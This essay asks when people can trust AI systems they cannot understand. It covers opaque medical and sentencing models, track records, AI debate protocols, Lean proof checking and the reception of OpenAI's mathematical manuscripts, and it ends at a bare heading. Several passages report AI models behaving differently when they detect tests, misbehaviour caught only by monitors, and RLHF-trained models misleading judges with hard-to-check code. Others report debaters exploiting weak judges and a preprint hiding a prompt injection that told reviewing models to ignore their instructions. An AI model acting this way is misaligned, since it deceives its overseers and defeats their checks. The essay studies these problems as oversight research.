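Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They trusted these drugs because patients got better. For newer drugs, the evidence usually comes from randomised trials, which compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who don't.

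Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

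Some medical ethicists conclude that we should treat opaque programs like drugs. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, whether or not anybody knows how it works. It could likewise approve a program for one task, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, after a trial comparing it with current practice. On this view, insisting on a program that doctors understand can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 patients have a tumour. An opaque program finds 95 of the tumours and a readable one finds 90, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the readable program will miss five more tumours.

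That calculation leaves out the doctors who have to act on the warnings. If they act on 95 per cent of the warnings they can understand but only 80 per cent of the opaque ones, about 86 patients are treated with the readable program and 76 with the opaque one. These figures are invented, and real ones could favour either program, so a hospital should test a program together with the people who will use it. That test would still measure results, so the need for it doesn't show that a good record is not enough.

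The bigger difficulty is that a program can have an accurate record on the wrong question. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could safely go home might have discharged some of the patients in most danger, and nobody could have detected this problem from the network's accuracy on past patients. Defenders of tested accuracy reply that a hospital should use the network only to predict who is likely to die under the usual care, since that is all its data can support. That is good advice, but somebody first has to notice that this is different from predicting who can safely go home, which is easier if they can see how the network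 uses a diagnosis of asthma.

### Readable models that do as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that people usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of past offences. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Her team gained much more from being able to interpret the results, because this exposed errors in the data that they could correct.

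Her main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It estimates how likely somebody is to be arrested again, using more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
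3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3 per cent of forms that record only age, sex and prior offences. Many of the mistakes on the longer forms would hardly change the score, while a wrong age could reverse the short list's prediction. But a defendant can spot a wrong age and show the court what difference it makes, whereas neither the defendant nor the judge can work out how a mistake affected a COMPAS score.

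COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS omits it. The four rules also omit it, but anyone who reads them can see that.

This is a strong argument against COMPAS but a weaker one against machines that exceed human understanding. COMPAS is opaque because the company that sells it keeps it secret. Rudin herself notes that, according to its documentation, people could interpret COMPAS if the company published it.

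She is also sceptical of adding a second program to explain an opaque one. If the explanations match the original program 90 per cent of the time, a user can't tell which 10 per cent are wrong, and if they always matched, nobody would need the original. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that a network relied on, but they can look much alike for different answers. Rudin shows two for the same picture of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that are essentially the same. A heat map may therefore show a radiologist which part of a scan the network relied on, but not how the network used it.

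Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. People who consider tested accuracy sufficient could accept this rule, since it would not reduce accuracy. They disagree with her about cases where the opaque model performs better. As of 2018, she had worked on many high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice and finance, and had not yet found one that required a complete black box.

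That claim is harder to defend for the systems of 2025 and 2026. The diagnostic system that Microsoft described in 2025 works on difficult cases from a medical journal, and a short list of rules could hardly do the same. Readable neural networks still need far more computing power than ordinary ones. The dispute now also covers what AI systems do, as well as what they predict. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra partly because of its record in simulated coding tasks, although its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

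### Judging a method that exceeds human abilities

Scientists already faced a similar problem with computer simulations. The philosopher Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is "essentially" opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. COMPAS is opaque to a judge only in the first sense. Most simulations are opaque to everybody in the second sense, because they have too many steps for any group of people to examine.

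Science used to rely on theories and models that suited human minds. Now a computer does part of the work between the theory and the prediction, and nobody can follow that part in detail. People therefore have to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, which Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament."

People can test a method without following each of its steps. They can check a thermometer in melting ice without a theory of heat. Similarly, scientists can run a simulation on cases where they know the answer, compare its predictions with later observations, or check it against a separate program written by another team. All of these tests add to the method's record.

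Following each step a machine takes might not help much anyway. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

Humphreys traces essential opacity to the limits of human beings, which fits how people usually argue about those limits. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from their users' limitations. If he is right, training overseers better would not remove that opacity.

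### People can't explain themselves either

Human decision-makers are opaque too, and some philosophers complain that we hold machines to a higher standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to a British parliamentary committee's view that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. Judges couldn't pass that test. They give reasons, but appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was telling the truth. Zerilli and colleagues also cite research suggesting that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

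The classic evidence that people misreport their own reasons comes from a series of small experiments that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

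In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers later asked them to name a detergent, expecting that pair to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the related words doubled the share of expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason, and gave explanations like "My mother uses Tide".

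Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the word pairs may not have been the main cause of an answer, so the student whose mother used Tide could have been partly right. People in the stocking experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, but this seems less likely to explain the reasons they gave before anyone had mentioned position. The experiments show that a sincere and sensible explanation can be wrong, not that people can never report their reasons correctly.

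Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges, recruiters and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported in Young, 2022).

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Hill sets out the objection in two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. The experiments are relevant only to the first premise. The second is doubtful because people might reasonably want more transparency from machines than from humans, or more from both.

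Zerilli and colleagues think a machine should give the kind of reasons that people give each other. For example, a car insurer's program might tell a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10 per cent of his driving at night. For high-stakes decisions, they also want regular audits of how well the person or machine performs.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a stricter standard for machines than for people. They use the example of a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and an automatic system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design let a single faulty sensor have disastrous effects. It would not help them to hear that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided"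 to correct it. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what a program does than for what another person does.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that some machines have no reasons that people could put into ordinary words. A network might recognise dogs by combining the colour values of several pixels in a formula such as x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³. No everyday belief about dogs corresponds to this formula, so people have to use the network's design to explain its output. But for a large network, the design may include billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Demanding a full explanation would then amount to banning such networks, and Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that other considerations can sometimes override the stricter standard.

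The argument about responsibility is the better one. We put up with the opacity of a judge's brain and rely on appeals because we can't open the brain up and repair it. That excuse doesn't cover an opaque program when somebody could build a clearer one at reasonable cost. Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard would probably be justified for machines that become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, which are the machines that most worry defenders of human limits.

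### When a record is enough

These arguments show that the third premise is false as a general rule, since people can sometimes tell good decisions from bad by testing alone. But a good record supports trust only under certain conditions. The table compares a scan-reading program, used in the hospital that tested it, with a capable AI agent given a new kind of task, such as reorganising a company's computer systems.

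| Condition | Program that reads scans | Agent on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| New cases resemble the tested ones | Holds while the patients and scanners stay similar | Fails, or holds only loosely |
| People notice failures | Mostly holds, though some errors take years to appear | Often fails |
| People can bear the losses while they learn | Holds if doctors can withdraw the program | Depends on what the agent is able to do |
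| The system behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Very likely holds | Unknown |

The first condition can fail even for scans. Rudin describes a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything in the patient's body. Such a network could do well in one hospital and badly in another with different equipment. People have to generalise much further from an agent's record. Success at 100 varied tasks is some evidence about the next one, and employers judge people in much the same way. But testers tend to choose tasks that are short, safe and easy to mark, and the next task may be none of these.

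An agent can also fail without anyone noticing. If it leaves a security hole in a program that otherwise works, users will count the job as a success, and the agent's record will improve. Astra's record similarly includes only the misbehaviour that a monitor caught. Inspectors can partly fix this by thoroughly examining a random sample of the agent's work, if they can recognise a fault when they see one.

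A machine that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling n independent cases without a failure, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. So after 3,000 similar cases without a failure, people can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, they would need three million cases without a failure. That may be possible for a program that reads scans, but nobody will let an agent run a power grid three million times to measure its blackout rate. If a single failure would be irreversible, people need to trust the machine before it has the relevant record.

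The last condition is the hardest to check because a machine, unlike a drug in a trial, may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Language models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they are probably being tested. Suppose one model is safe and another behaves well only when it detects a test. If the second model detects every test, both will always pass, so a thousand passes give no evidence about which one we have.

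More testing of the same kind can't solve this problem. People need different evidence, such as readable reasoning, a reliable look at the model's internal computations, or a proof, which can cover cases nobody has tried. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for capable agents than for medical classifiers. People can also make a record more useful by restricting the agent. If it is only allowed to propose changes, and a person can undo each one, its overseers can tolerate its early mistakes and learn from them.

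### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and the courts. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines.

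These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The article doesn't require overseers to follow every step a system took to reach its result, so an opaque classifier with a good record could comply. Overseers are still expected to detect "anomalies" and "unexpected performance". With a classifier, they can compare its error rate with the rate in earlier tests. An agent on a new task has no earlier rate to compare, and unexpected behavior may not be a fault, since a brilliant plan would also be unexpected.

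## Checking an answer without understanding how it was found

An overseer can sometimes check a machine's unexpected answer directly, without relying on its track record or an explanation of its reasoning. Suppose a machine reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Finding these factors by trying the prime numbers in order would take 23 attempts, but anyone can do the multiplication on paper in a minute. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. Today's computers can multiply two 300-digit numbers almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets them factor a well-chosen 600-digit number. The multiplication is an equally good check whether the machine found the factors by luck or by a method nobody could follow.

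Computer scientists use two classes of yes-or-no questions, P and NP, to describe the difference between finding an answer and checking one. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time when given the right evidence, such as the two factors. Most experts believe that NP contains questions outside P, which would mean that for some questions, finding an answer is harder than checking it. Proving this is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

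Many important decisions come without such evidence. If a machine recommends a treatment as the best available, the doctor can confirm this only by ruling out every alternative. A second machine could help by looking for a better treatment.

### Two machines and one judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training machines on a game. Two machines, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and that machine wins while the other loses. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob might reply that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination, because the debate follows a single line of disagreement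 until one side has no answer.

Their mathematical example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are actually six. Whenever Bob disputes a count, Alice has to divide the range in two and give a count for each half, and Bob then says which count is wrong.

| Numbers in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | The half Bob disputes |
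|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, and 3 from 9 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, and 2 from 13 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, and 1 from 15 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 for 15, and 0 for 16 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime, but the judge knows it is 3 times 5. The judge had to check four easy additions and one number. Doubling the range adds only one row to the table, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rows. If Alice had said six at the start and stayed honest, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

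Irving and colleagues prove that a debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees evidence from a single machine can settle only the questions in NP. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably much larger. It includes, for example, the question of who wins at Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves.

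To see where the extra power comes from, let H be the judge's quick test and q the question. With one machine, the answer is "yes" if there is some evidence x for which H(q, x) is true. With two machines, the answer is "yes" if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for *every* reply y. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE.

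The theorem assumes that both machines have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the test without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. With real machines and people, the method depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they give several reasons why that claim might not hold. Judges may stick to what they already believe. Some good arguments combine many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one of them. A judge may also lose track of a debate of 100 statements, even if each is easy to check.

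Debate between two machines can let a judge check an answer without understanding how it was found. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Both machines agree that "the free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. The remaining dispute might be whether the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that this follows from what the machines have agreed. The researchers expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and nobody knows how often such a judge would miss a hidden flaw.

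In their own experiment, the judge was a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When one program argued for the correct digit and another for a wrong one, each revealing three pixels, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time. The programs could not misreport a pixel, which made it much easier to argue for the correct digit.

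### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half was wrong. A dishonest Alice can win if she builds an argument in which neither machine can find the mistake. Suppose she claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows one of her claims is false. But to say which one, he would have to find a factor, and he can't. This "obfuscated arguments" problem has turned up in experiments as well as in theory.

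*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job from finding the false claim to estimating the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has made 100 claims and neither machine knows which one is false, Bob can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks, Bob's estimate is almost certainly off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little.

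They prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from winning without vastly more computation than she needs. But an honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each of its claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two thirds of studies of a drug found that it works. A sixth of the studies could turn out to be worthless and the majority would still not be against the drug, which gives ρ = 4. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, and a 1 per cent doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

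The method therefore works well for questions that people settle by weighing a lot of evidence, but poorly for long deductive proofs. The judge rejects an argument that is correct but unstable, which is safe but loses a good answer. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks with every level of the debate. At ρ = 4 and a depth of five, it is 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims at each level. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, so Alice has to divide her argument into very few claims at each level.

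The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### How real judges do

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. It covers 507 judgements on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). When a single machine argued for one answer (known as consultancy), accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

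Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so 57.6 per cent is not much to rely on when a decision matters. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when several people voted and the researchers weighted the votes. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but the improvement there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

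Language models made less reliable judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall may be due to chance. In panels of copies of the same model, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

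In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve programming problems or logic puzzles and another criticise the solution, while a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested what the critic said. In the two failures, the judge mostly summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern could help in choosing critics and judges. They also found that a single criticism helped about as much as a longer debate.

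Most people who use AI today ask one model, perhaps with some follow-up questions, and have no critic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is the same arrangement as consultancy. In earlier consultancy experiments, many human judges went wrong because the machine had obscured the relevant evidence.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics is the best place to see how far checking can go, because a computer can do the checking. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the proof is a million lines long and nobody has read it.

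People still have to check a few things. The author might have added an axiom that assumes what they wanted to prove, or left in a "sorry", which Lean allows in place of a missing step. Both are easy to search for. It is harder to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A machine could therefore "refute" the school rule that (a − b) + b = a, since (3 − 5) + 5 gives 5 instead of 3. The kernel would correctly accept this refutation, but someone who thought it was about ordinary subtraction would have learned something false.

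People can still have far less to read. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean proofs and a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reports that no "sorry" remained. The software company noze notes, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, that an accompanying file lists the twelve main statements and the axioms behind them, so someone checking the translation can read those statements instead of the whole manuscript. They would also need to read the definitions that the statements use. According to the same file, only AI agents had reviewed the work so far.

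### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The company sorts them into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

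About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to read the manuscripts to check the others. If the same percentage applies to the families, more than 200 of them lack a formal proof. If each took a specialist one month to check, checking them all would take about 18 years of work, whereas the model produced each result in a few hours.

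OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more, Retraction Watch reports. Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his area. Seven seemed notable to him, and only one had been verified in Lean.

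Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Opinions on the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin" (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)).

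Others were thrilled. Michael Douglas of Harvard University spoke of a new era. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote about a result related to the Riemann Hypothesis, saying that a human who had produced it would get an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). But the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called the release a demonstration of power (Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

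OpenAI had reported a month earlier that its model found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize Problem, in 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took 17 more (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). If machines can write formal proofs this quickly, the shortage of referees may be temporary, though people would still have to read the statements and decide which ones matter.

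### What a theorem is worth if nobody understands it

Some theorems are useful to people who don't understand the proof. If a proof shows that a railway's signalling program never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track, passengers are equally safe whether or not an engineer can follow the proof. The same goes for a proof that a new algorithm always gives the right answer. In both cases people want to be sure that the result is true, and a sound proof checker gives them that assurance.

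Mathematicians usually want more than a verified answer. They value a proof of an old conjecture largely for its methods, which they can use on other problems. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports the worry that they won't be able to build on solutions when they don't know how the machine reached them. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already protested in an open letter that AI companies' race to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics.

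The worry is reasonable, but people can sometimes explain a proof after it has been found. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, and that the result has since led to further work. Even when nobody has explained a proof, people can stop looking for counterexamples and study the proof for as long as they like. With 372 families at once, though, there may not be enough people willing to do so.

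Mathematics casts doubt on the third premise of the case for human limits, that people can judge only machines they understand. People can know that a Lean proof is right even if no one can understand it. But they have to understand the statement to know what the machine has proved. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that people have to understand what they are checking but not how the machine found it.

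### When people reward what looks right

Few decisions outside mathematics and programming have a formal test. People judging an essay, a business plan or a summary of a long report often have to go by how convincing it seems, so a model trained on their verdicts can improve its score by becoming more convincing. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used the standard method of training on human approval and asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people approved of its answers more often and were more likely to accept wrong ones. On programming problems, the trained model wrote tangled code in which errors were harder to see.

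Those models were much weaker than today's, but the problem hasn't gone away. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained debating models with a weaker model as the judge. The debaters got better at mathematical reasoning but learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 experiment, training by debate led to less reward hacking than training on a machine judge's ratings alone. So a debating opponent seems to help, but it doesn't make the judge reliable.

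A machine judge can also fall for tricks that wouldn't work on a person. Retraction Watch describes a preprint with hidden text in one of its figures, instructing any language model reviewing the paper to ignore its previous instructions and write a good review. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so a human referee would probably have missed it.

Another approach is to train the machine to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a small model, the verifier, learned to tell right ones from wrong ones. The prover had to convince the verifier of correct solutions in some rounds and, in a "sneaky" role, of wrong ones in others. The sneaky solutions showed the verifier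 what to look out for. As training went on, people given little time to check the honest prover's solutions also judged them more accurately.

A prover trained only to be right solved more problems than one that also had to be legible, but its solutions became harder for people to check. To avoid this trade-off, one model could find the answer and another explain it, though the explanation might then have little to do with how the first model reached the answer. Elasky and colleagues also observe that the method rewards reasoning that is easy to follow, which doesn't make the conclusion true. A clear argument is safer than a muddled one only if readers use the clarity to look for mistakes.

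### An accurate machine has to be able to say "don't know"

If people are such unreliable judges, it would be convenient to have a machine that is never wrong and let it do the checking. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no such machine can do everything people can. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" whenever it likes.
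- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every single problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. It is enough if it sometimes succeeds.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. Suppose that A is a system that checks programs and says whether they always come to a stop, and that A itself always finishes. Now somebody writes a program G that works like this:

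1. G asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

If A answered "yes", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never answers "yes", and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short argument and conclude that G always stops, but A can't give that answer. People have solved a problem that A can't solve, so A doesn't have human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that don't always finish, to planning problems, and to checking whether a program ever does something harmful. They also cover systems whose probabilities are only roughly right. For any such system, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but the system gives no answer about it.

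In the 1930s, Gödel and Turing used the same kind of self-reference to show that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system and that no program can decide for every program whether it stops. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim, as some philosophers have, that this means human minds can do something no machine can. The people in their proof get their advantage by assuming that A is accurate, and their conclusion may be wrong if A isn't. A second machine that made the same assumption about A could solve the problem too, although somebody could then write a similar program to defeat that machine.

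The theorem does not support keeping machines below the human level, though it may sound as if it does. Under its definition, a system does not count as having human-level reasoning if it misses one contrived problem about itself, even if it can prove hundreds of theorems that no person could. The result also applies to very weak systems. A program that answers "don't know" to everything is accurate, and people can safely trust it. Nothing in the proof suggests that machines become less trustworthy as they become more able.

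It does matter for the checking standard. People who want a checker that never makes a false claim have to let it decline some questions, and they need another way to decide those, such as asking a person or not running the program. If they require a yes or no every time, A will be wrong about G either way, because G runs forever if A says "yes" and stops if A says "no".

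## What is lost when machines are held to human methods

A rule that keeps machines to human methods gives up some good answers, just as a checker that may answer "don't know" gives up some true answers so that it never gives a false one. The number lost is usually hard to estimate, because nobody sees the discoveries a restricted machine failed to make. The board game Go is an exception, since researchers have built strong programs with and without human examples and played them against each other.

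### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, started from human play. One neural network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to predict who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to pick promising moves and the second to judge the positions they led to. It could therefore choose a move that hardly any expert would play, if the second network rated the resulting positions highly enough. Move 37 of the second game was such a move, and it surprised both the commentators and Lee.

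In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that never saw a human game. It started with random weights and learned as follows:

1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 simulated lines of play, guided by its network. This usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
2. It plays the game against itself to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
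3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its predictions of the winner come closer to what happened.
4. The improved network guides the next round of games.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Training without human games doesn't explain the whole improvement, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. A newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a player 200 points ahead wins about 75 per cent of games, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

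Two other comparisons are fairer. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some features that engineers designed by hand. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, yet it lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program played better within its first 24 hours of training.

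The network that better predicted human moves was therefore the weaker player, and an approval standard that means "do what people would do" would have favoured it. The difference in predictions is fairly small, though. The self-taught network agreed with professionals about half the time, and its larger, stronger version agreed slightly more often (51.3 per cent). AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences before settling on variations that nobody had known. Much of what people had learned about Go was evidently right, so a machine held to human methods would have lost out only where that knowledge was wrong or incomplete.

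### The bitter lesson

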